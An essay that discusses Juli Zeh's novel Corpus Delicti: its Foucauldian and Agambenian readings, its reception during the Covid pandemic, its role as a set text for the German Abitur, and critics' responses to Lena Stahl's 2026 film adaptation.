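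Hilmes probably goes too far in calling health only an example. A state founded on religion could also convict an innocent man, but not because his blood came from another man's marrow. Zeh needed a state that trusts bodily evidence over testimony to make that mistake.

### Foucault and the examination chair

The other main reading is biopolitical, and Juster sets it out at length. According to Juster, Zeh says in *Fragen zu „Corpus Delicti“* that she studied texts by Michel Foucault and Giorgio Agamben while writing. This is good reason to look for both thinkers in the novel, although it doesn't prove that any given scene illustrates them. Zeh insists that an author's interpretation counts for no more than anyone else's. She told readers that literature has no bosses, so it would be unfair to use her answers against a teacher.

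Foucault, a French philosopher and historian, argued that power in modern Europe moved away from the sovereign's right to kill subjects or let them live. Modern governments mainly try to keep people alive and to lengthen, strengthen and regulate their lives. He described two stages in this change. The first was *discipline*, which watches and trains individual bodies, for instance in schools and barracks. The second, from the late eighteenth century, was the management of *populations*, which deals with births, deaths and diseases across whole groups and needs central coordination.

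Juster ties discipline to the scene in which Mia sits half-naked in the examination chair while a kindly official doctor scans her arm. Cables hang from her wrists, back and temples, and loudspeakers play the sounds of her heartbeat, blood and synaptic impulses, like "an orchestra of madmen" tuning up. The marriage rules, which affect the health of the next generation far more than that of the couple, belong to the second level.

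Hilmes thinks Zeh acts out biopolitics in the novel without analysing it, and quotes a description of health that fits the chair even better. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, citing a surgeon, described health as "life in the silence of the organs", meaning that a healthy person doesn't notice her body. The Method, however, draws as much attention to Mia's organs as it can to find out whether she is healthy.

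Foucault's theory also fits the ending, perhaps better than any other part of the book. Juster notes that for Foucault, death is the limit of this kind of power, the point at which a person escapes it. Moritz escapes this way. Mia is ready to be frozen, but the state pardons her and so makes her live.

The theory fits Kramer less well. Foucault described power as spread over many institutions and habits, with no single person in command. The women of the watch house and the citizens who file their sleep reports without being threatened fit that description. But Kramer seems to steer the whole trial by himself, so a reader could conclude that the Method would be tolerable with a better journalist in charge.

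Juster also draws on Foucault's account of racism. Foucault asked how a form of power devoted to life could lead to killing on the scale of the twentieth century, and answered that racism divides people into those whose lives deserve protection and those whose lives do not. Nazi Germany was his extreme case. Juster thinks Zeh replaces that division with one between healthy and unhealthy people. Zeh makes a similar connection in her book of questions, where she writes that anyone who wants to optimise life must also devalue some of it.

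Juster cites Moritz as evidence that the Method places little value on the sick. Zeh explains that Moritz's leukaemia was a stain on the system, because screening and controlled partner choice should have prevented it, and that the Method tried to erase it from the files. That may help to explain why nobody at his trial thought of the transplant. But the same state had cured him. Although it was ashamed of his childhood illness and suspicious of him as an adult, that is very different from killing him for being ill.

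Alt's *Verkörperungen der (Ohn-)Macht bei Juli Zeh* (2021) offers a more modest version of the biopolitical reading and extends it to Zeh's novels *Spieltrieb* and *Leere Herzen*. Alt argues that systems of control despise the body because it partly escapes them. This fits Mia early in the novel, when she gives orders to her body from a command centre behind her eyes and has never respected it.

### Agamben and the chip

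The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben approaches the same subject through law. He starts from *homo sacer*, a figure in ancient Roman law whom anyone could kill without punishment but nobody could sacrifice to the gods. Agamben uses the name for people whom a state has stripped of all legal protection, leaving only their "bare life". They appear in a *state of exception*, when a government claims an emergency and suspends the law. His chief example is the decree of 28 February 1933, issued the day after the Reichstag fire, which suspended basic rights in Germany and stayed in force for twelve years.

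Zeh clearly alludes to this theory. Kramer tells Mia that the laws of the state of exception apply to enemies of the Method. Mia says that she is now technically a saint, and the German word for "saint" also means "sacred one". In the last chapter she hands Kramer the bloody chip she has pulled out of her arm and tells him that this is Mia Holl, his lawful property. She says that what is left of her belongs to nobody and therefore to everybody. It is completely at their mercy and so completely free, which she calls "a sacred state".

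Scholars disagree about what this state allows the Method to do to Mia. According to Juster, Carla Gottwein (2010) thinks the Method may expel Mia from the legal system but not torture her. Juster replies that the Method has power over her whole life, including the power to torture her. Juster is surely right on Agamben's terms, since someone whom anyone may kill can hardly have a right not to be hurt. Carrie Smith-Prei (2012) sees Mia's position more hopefully. In her reading, Mia withdraws into her own body in prison and becomes inaccessible to both the Method and the rebels who speak in her name. Smith-Prei calls this the point at which resistance becomes possible.

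The pardon is a problem for both readings. Juster reads the removal of the chip as the end of the Method's power over Mia, but within a few pages the state has taken her back and planned her resocialisation. Agamben's *homo sacer* is someone the law has abandoned, but Mia has a defence lawyer, five judges, a written verdict and a successful plea for clemency. One could say that by the end she suffers from too much legal attention. Agamben's concept is a very good fit for the cell where guards torture her, but a much weaker one for the courtroom.

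Juster also claims that any citizen who fails the health criteria automatically becomes a *homo sacer*. The morning's cases in Room 20/09 contradict this, since a man with too much caffeine in his blood gets only a written warning.

She is more convincing about a quieter scene. When Sophie, the judge, asks about the missing reports, Mia says she had thought her pain was a private matter. "Private matter?" Sophie asks in astonishment, and wants the term explained. Agamben warned that modern politics erases the line between the household and the state, and in this scene the line has already gone, although Sophie is friendly and nobody has declared an emergency.

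### Readers in the pandemic

Zeh's *Fragen zu „Corpus Delicti“* appeared on 25 May 2020. An invented interviewer puts questions to her that imitate the letters readers had sent since 2009. The book's subtitle is the question of when the term "health dictatorship" will turn from polemic into a description of reality. Zeh must have written most of the book before anyone was thinking about Covid rules, although the timing made the subtitle sound like a comment on the lockdown. Print files for the publisher's sample are dated 8 April, only seventeen days after Germany's governments agreed on nationwide contact restrictions.

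Inside, Zeh answers the subtitle's question fairly plainly, saying that real society will not end in a health dictatorship. She explains that dystopias exaggerate present tendencies to make them visible and are not forecasts, so citing her as the prophet of the lockdown contradicts her own account.

Some of the others must have read very differently by the time the book came out. In a passage that Held reprints, Zeh describes a society that has given up solidarity for social control, where every fellow citizen is a possible source of infection and people wear masks in the street to protect themselves. A month before publication, the German states began requiring masks in shops and on trains.

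Ordinary readers connected the novel to the pandemic without Zeh's help. On 1 May 2020, a Goodreads reviewer wrote that she had enjoyed it partly because a health dictatorship seemed very tangible to many people just then, and the measures against the virus did restrict freedom. She also found the book rather preachy, as she said dystopias can be. Its roughly 20,000 ratings on the site average 3.3 stars out of five.

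Juster, writing in 2023, draws the strongest political conclusion. She thinks the novel can serve as a warning that citizens who fear illness and death will submit to undemocratic procedures, wrongly believing that this protects their health. Her claim is hard to test because she doesn't name any Covid rule that she considers undemocratic.

The first of three good reasons to resist the comparison is that infection control protects other people. Someone who skips her exercise bicycle harms at most herself, but someone who goes to a party with Covid may fatally infect a stranger. Wearing a mask for a neighbour's sake is also an act of solidarity, which is close to the opposite of what Zeh describes. The Method could try the same defence, but in the novel even the common cold died out decades ago, and the duties remain although the danger has gone.

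The German rules also had to expire, whereas nobody under the Method seems ever to have asked when the urine tests might stop. From November 2020, the Infection Protection Act limited most Covid ordinances to four weeks at a time. The states could renew them and often did, which weakened the limit in practice, but each renewal required a new decision that somebody had to justify.

People could also challenge the restrictions in court, and sometimes they won. In October 2020 the highest administrative court of Baden-Württemberg suspended a ban on hotel stays for travellers from districts with many infections. In November 2021, however, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfews and contact limits that the federal government had introduced that spring. A number of German lawyers thought the second ruling too lenient on the government, and critics could say so in print without losing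 a job or a flat.

These replies weaken the talk of dictatorship more than they weaken Zeh's worry about blame. In *Fragen zu „Corpus Delicti“*, she writes that a society that treats health as success and illness as a kind of failure is well on the way to becoming inhumane. People who caught Covid and then had to explain where they had been and whom they had met might see some truth in that, even if they agreed with every rule.

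## From examination text to cinema film, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2025, many of the novel's new readers were teenagers who had to read it for the Abitur, the examination that qualifies German pupils for university. Each of the sixteen states runs its own Abitur, but they share a common pool of examination tasks, managed by the IQB institute in Berlin, to make results easier to compare. Pupils in different states can answer a shared task about a novel only if they have all read it, so the states also agree on books.

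### How a book gets onto the list, and off it

According to the IQB's *Aufgaben für das Fach Deutsch* (2026), the states set two works for three examination years at a time and announce them four years before the first examination. The list so far runs to 2031:

| Examination years | Play | Prose work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Goethe, *Faust I* | Hans-Ulrich Treichel, *Der Verlorene* |
| 2023–2025 | Georg Büchner, *Woyzeck* | Juli Zeh, *Corpus Delicti* |
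| 2026–2028 | Heinrich von Kleist, *Der zerbrochne Krug* | Jenny Erpenbeck, *Heimsuchung* |
| 2029–2031 | Bertolt Brecht, *Der gute Mensch von Sezuan* | Charlotte Gneuß, *Gittersee* |

Each pair joins a famous older play to a much newer prose work. *Woyzeck* suits Zeh's novel well. Büchner's hero is a poor soldier. A doctor pays him to live on peas as an experiment and scolds him for urinating in the street instead of saving his urine for a test.

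If the states kept to their four-year rule, they announced Zeh's novel as an examination text in 2019, before the pandemic. The first pupils to take the examination on it had worn masks for part of their time at school.

The lists change so often partly to help teachers. In *Fachbrief Nr. 41 Deutsch*, a circular to Berlin's German teachers, Metzler and Haupt explain that the books change in one year and the general topics, such as literature around 1800, in another. Teachers therefore never have to replace everything at once and can reuse older material.

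### Which states required it

In Hesse, pupils in both basic and advanced courses had to read the novel for the 2024 Abitur. The Hessisches Kultusministerium's *Hinweise zur Vorbereitung auf die schriftlichen Abiturprüfungen im Landesabitur 2024* (2022) assigns it and *Woyzeck* to the second of the four half-years before the examination. The same letter lists Eggers's *The Circle* for English, so pupils who took both subjects read the two dystopias within a year of each other. In the letter, dated June 2022, the ministry warned that it might still have to shorten the list because of the pandemic.

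Baden-Württemberg required the novel at its general schools from the 2023 examination. According to the Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Schriftliche Abiturprüfung an den Beruflichen Gymnasien 2025 und 2026* (2023), the state's vocational schools had it on their higher-level list until 2025. Erpenbeck's novel replaced it in 2026. Berlin no longer sets *Corpus Delicti* for 2026 either, although Metzler and Haupt remark that teachers there know it well from earlier years. An examination-preparation book for Berlin and Brandenburg includes an advanced-course exercise that pairs the novel with Sophocles' *Antigone*, according to the contents listed by the bookseller Lehmanns.

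Bavaria joined the shared reading list only in 2026, just after Zeh's novel had left it. The Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Unterricht und Kultus explains in *Gemeinsame Abituraufgabenpools der Länder* (2024) that Bavaria is joining because a state without the common books cannot use the shared tasks unless it alters them first.

Even between 2023 and 2025, the novel's place on the list did not guarantee an examination question about it, because the states choose from the pool. Saxony-Anhalt's higher-level paper, *Schriftliche Abiturprüfung 2023* (2023), contains no task on *Corpus Delicti*, but it uses a speech by the critic Iris Radisch that the IQB had put into that year's pool.

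The shared works for 2027 are those by Kleist and Erpenbeck. Tageblatt's *Bildgewaltige Romanverfilmung* (2026), published in late September, still calls Zeh's novel compulsory reading in some states, but its introduction names none. The claim could be correct, since a state may add its own books, as Hesse did with E.T.A. Hoffmann's *Der Sandmann*. It could also be based on lists that had already expired.

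### What teachers do with it

Held, whose worksheets for Baden-Württemberg supplied several of the passages discussed earlier, plans 20 to 26 lessons on the novel. She recommends it because it is topical and easy to read, and she suggests connecting it with the debate about Covid measures. The plan is long partly because she also uses the novel to introduce pupils to the *literarische Erörterung*, an essay in which they argue for and against a claim about a book.

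Some of her exercises are playful. Pupils write the advertisement Mia's neighbours would place to find a new tenant after she moves out. They also answer Harro Albrecht's article in favour of "a little dictatorship" with a letter to the editor, and debate who has won at the end of the novel.

Held also asks whether Mia is a modern Antigone. Sophocles' Antigone dies for burying her brother against the king's orders. Both women put loyalty to a dead brother above the state, which treats this as an attack on its authority. But Antigone knows from the start what she must do, because the gods' law ranks above the king's, while Mia has no such law to appeal to and hesitates for most of the book. Noticing this difference gives pupils a good way into the novel, because Mia's difficulty is that she has been brought up to trust the same reasoning that condemned her brother.

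### An examination task, worked through

Pupils in several states may have encountered Zeh's writing in an examination before they had to read her novel. In the IQB's *Aufgabe für das Fach Deutsch* (2019), from the examination pool for 2019, pupils judge what Zeh demands of literature in a passage from her Frankfurt lectures on writing. The IQB's *Aufgabe für das Fach Deutsch* (2022) uses an essay of hers on fiction and truth.

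The pool task on the novel itself, the IQB's *Aufgabe für das Fach Deutsch* (2023), is for the higher level. It starts from a sentence in a theatre review for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in which the journalist Barbara Hordych wrote that Moritz's suicide turns Mia from a well-behaved yes-woman into an icon of the resistance movement Right to Illness. Pupils have to discuss how far this is true and support their answer from the novel, which they may consult along with a dictionary.

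Hordych's sentence makes several claims, which a good answer treats separately. The first is that Mia was a yes-woman. Mia did exercise, eat and report as the state wished, and she tried to persuade her brother Moritz to conform. But the IQB's notes for markers also list evidence against this claim. Whatever she said about the Method, Mia had broken the rules with Moritz, kept away from community activities and helped him to kill himself, which let him escape his sentence for murder.

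Hordych also attributes Mia's change to her brother Moritz's suicide. Mia neglects her flat and her reports after his death, which supports the claim. But she keeps defending the Method to the ideal beloved, and she breaks with it publicly only after Rosentreter has proved Moritz innocent. The proof seems to have mattered at least as much as the death.

It is harder to decide whether Mia becomes an icon. Crowds demand her release, and the Right to Illness declares its solidarity with her and threatens violence. One objection in the IQB's notes is that she has no contact with the group and openly distances herself from it, but people can make an icon of someone who never joined them. A stronger objection is that Kramer deliberately builds her up as a figurehead so that the state can convict her. Some readers suspect that the group does not exist, in which case Kramer invented the movement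 as well as its icon.

An answer could therefore accept the word "icon", attributing it mainly to Kramer, and reject most of the rest. Another could defend Hordych by pointing out that without the suicide Mia would never have missed a sleep report. Understanding counts for about 70 per cent of the mark and presentation for about 30. Markers must give equal credit to solutions that are not in the notes, provided they fit the task, are factually correct and make sense.

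### Nobody is the text's boss

This marking rule is fairly close to Zeh's own view of interpretation. Pupils write to her when a classroom discussion has upset them or they cannot accept a teacher's reading. Zeh declines to settle these disputes because, in her view, literature has no bosses. She calls the old classroom question of what the author is trying to tell us "humbug" and says that every reader produces a new novel while reading.

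She bases this on how she usually works. She plans and researches as little as possible, compares writing to improvising at the piano, and often learns what is in a book only from her editor and readers. But she concedes that her rule applies only partly to *Corpus Delicti*, because her strategic everyday mind was also involved in writing it. She writes that the author may not have wanted to say anything in particular but did want to show something. It is therefore reasonable for a pupil to ask what Zeh intended with this novel, even if Zeh's answer doesn't settle what it means.

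Zeh's opinion carries more weight in the classroom than she would like. Held prints many extracts from Zeh's book of answers, on the state, the siblings, the witch and the genre. Held usually asks pupils to test these explanations against the novel, which is fair, but pupils facing an examination may find it safer to agree with the novelist.

Zeh's novel may return to examinations as an unseen text. From 2026, pupils in Berlin who interpret a literary text always get one they have not read in class, and the set books serve only for comparison. *Corpus Delicti* can be used as the unseen text now that it is no longer a set book. Metzler and Haupt suggest a task in which pupils interpret its ending and then compare the conduct of its judges with judicial conduct in Kleist's *Der zerbrochne Krug*.

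The comparison is clever because the court in both works needs the truth to stay hidden. In Kleist's comedy, a village judge has to find out who broke a jug, though he broke it himself. But an inspector from outside watches his trial and the judge loses his post, whereas nobody above Mia's judges wants to know the truth.

### Lena Stahl's film

The cinema film came too late for the pupils who had to know the novel for examinations under the shared list for 2023 to 2025. It had its world premiere at the Delphi Filmpalast in Berlin on 14 September 2026, more than a year after the last of those examinations, and opened in cinemas on 1 October. Lena Stahl wrote and directed it, and MOZ's *Film in Berlin* (2026) describes its budget as large. Hannah Herzsprung plays Mia, Alexander Fehling plays Kramer, and Damian Hardung, known from the television series *Maxton Hall*, plays Moritz.

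A pupil who had relied on the film would have got several facts about the novel wrong. The fullest account of the changes comes from Adrian (2026), in *Corpus Delicti [2026]*, a review on the website Treffpunkt-Kritik. In the film, Mia is a neurologist rather than a biologist. She is helping to develop a chip that reads the thoughts of paralysed patients and speaks them aloud, and next she wants to read the subconscious. Virtual assistants accompany people through the day. Every citizen's chip is in the wrist and records whom they meet. Opponents of the chip live in restricted zones outside the secure area, and Mia's father also opposes the Method.

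The film's changed order of events matters more than any of these inventions. When the novel's main story begins, Moritz is already dead, and Mia sits in her flat unable to do anything. In the film, Method Protection arrests him at her home, and she sets out to find the error while his case is still open. Rosentreter, who is her brother's lawyer in this version, believes him guilty. In July, film.at's *Zeh-Bestseller „Corpus Delicti“ im Kino* (2026) summed up the plot as a fight for truth and justice in which Mia becomes the hunted. Stahl gives her the initiative that the IQB's markers could find missing in the novel, but loses some of the grief that made Zeh's heroine unusual.

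The thought-reading chip is potentially the best of the additions. Zeh's Method can measure everything about a body, but it has to guess what people think, and Mia can keep an invisible companion whom no official can question. A state that could read thoughts would take away this privacy. The idea is not very far-fetched, since researchers have already given a few paralysed people implants that turn attempted speech into words. According to Adrian, however, Stahl introduces the chip prominently, hints at its use as a weapon and then hardly returns to it.

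### Too much of a thriller, or too little

LEONINE Studios, the film's distributor, describes the premiere in *CORPUS DELICTI feiert Weltpremiere in Berlin* (2026) as an evening full of emotion and intensity. Critics were less enthusiastic. Anna Maria Pahlke writes in epd Film's *Kritik zu Corpus Delicti* that most of the film looks like an average German television production that pretends to have something enormously important to say. She says its characters stand stiffly in well-chosen buildings and speak sentences that sound vaguely meaningful.

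Her main objection is that Stahl weakened the story by turning parts of it into a simple thriller. She argues that the novel's sharpness comes from its language, its arguments and counter-arguments, and how much Zeh leaves out. The criticism is serious because the film is about a state that rules largely by persuasion. But Stahl had respectable reasons for trying this. Popescu had found the debates between Kramer and Mia among the weaker parts of the novel, and Zeh herself once thought of rewriting the material as a thriller.

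Jan-Barra Hentschel, on the website nochnfilm.de, has nearly the opposite complaint, that the film could have been a little more exciting. He traces its cold concrete look to films such as *Fahrenheit 451* and *1984*, calls it nothing new, and concludes "Solid!" Adrian, who gives the film three points out of six, also doubts that it works as a crime story, because in the end it hardly matters who committed the murder if Moritz did not. Zeh's plot suggests that the thriller form need not have hurt the film. Her solution to the murder, in which a transplant explains a correct DNA match, is also her best argument against the Method, and a film could have used it to good effect.

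The critics disagree most about the images. Adrian thinks the visible expense proves that European productions can stand comparison with Hollywood, though he sees no clear purpose in the minimalism. Tageblatt's headline calls the adaptation visually powerful. The same headline appeared in other papers, including Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bildgewaltige Romanverfilmung* (2026), so it probably represents one agency critic's opinion. Pahlke admits that the glass and concrete look reliably dystopian, but she misses the small details that could show viewers how people live there.

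Adrian also thinks that Stahl makes the Method too attractive. Cancer is beaten, children have to play at having a cold because they have never had one, and people seem to give up surprisingly little in return. Zeh might not object to the Method looking attractive at first. In a comment that Held reprints, she says she wanted a world that initially looks like a positive utopia and only gradually turns out to be totalitarian at its core. Adrian complains that the film barely gets to the totalitarian side.

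A cynic, he adds, could conclude from the film that a surveillance state comes close to infallibility only when it has all the information. The novel can be read the same way, since the IQB's notes attribute Moritz's conviction to missing data about his leukaemia and transplant. Complete files might have saved him, but they would not have saved his sister, because Kramer made up the evidence against her.
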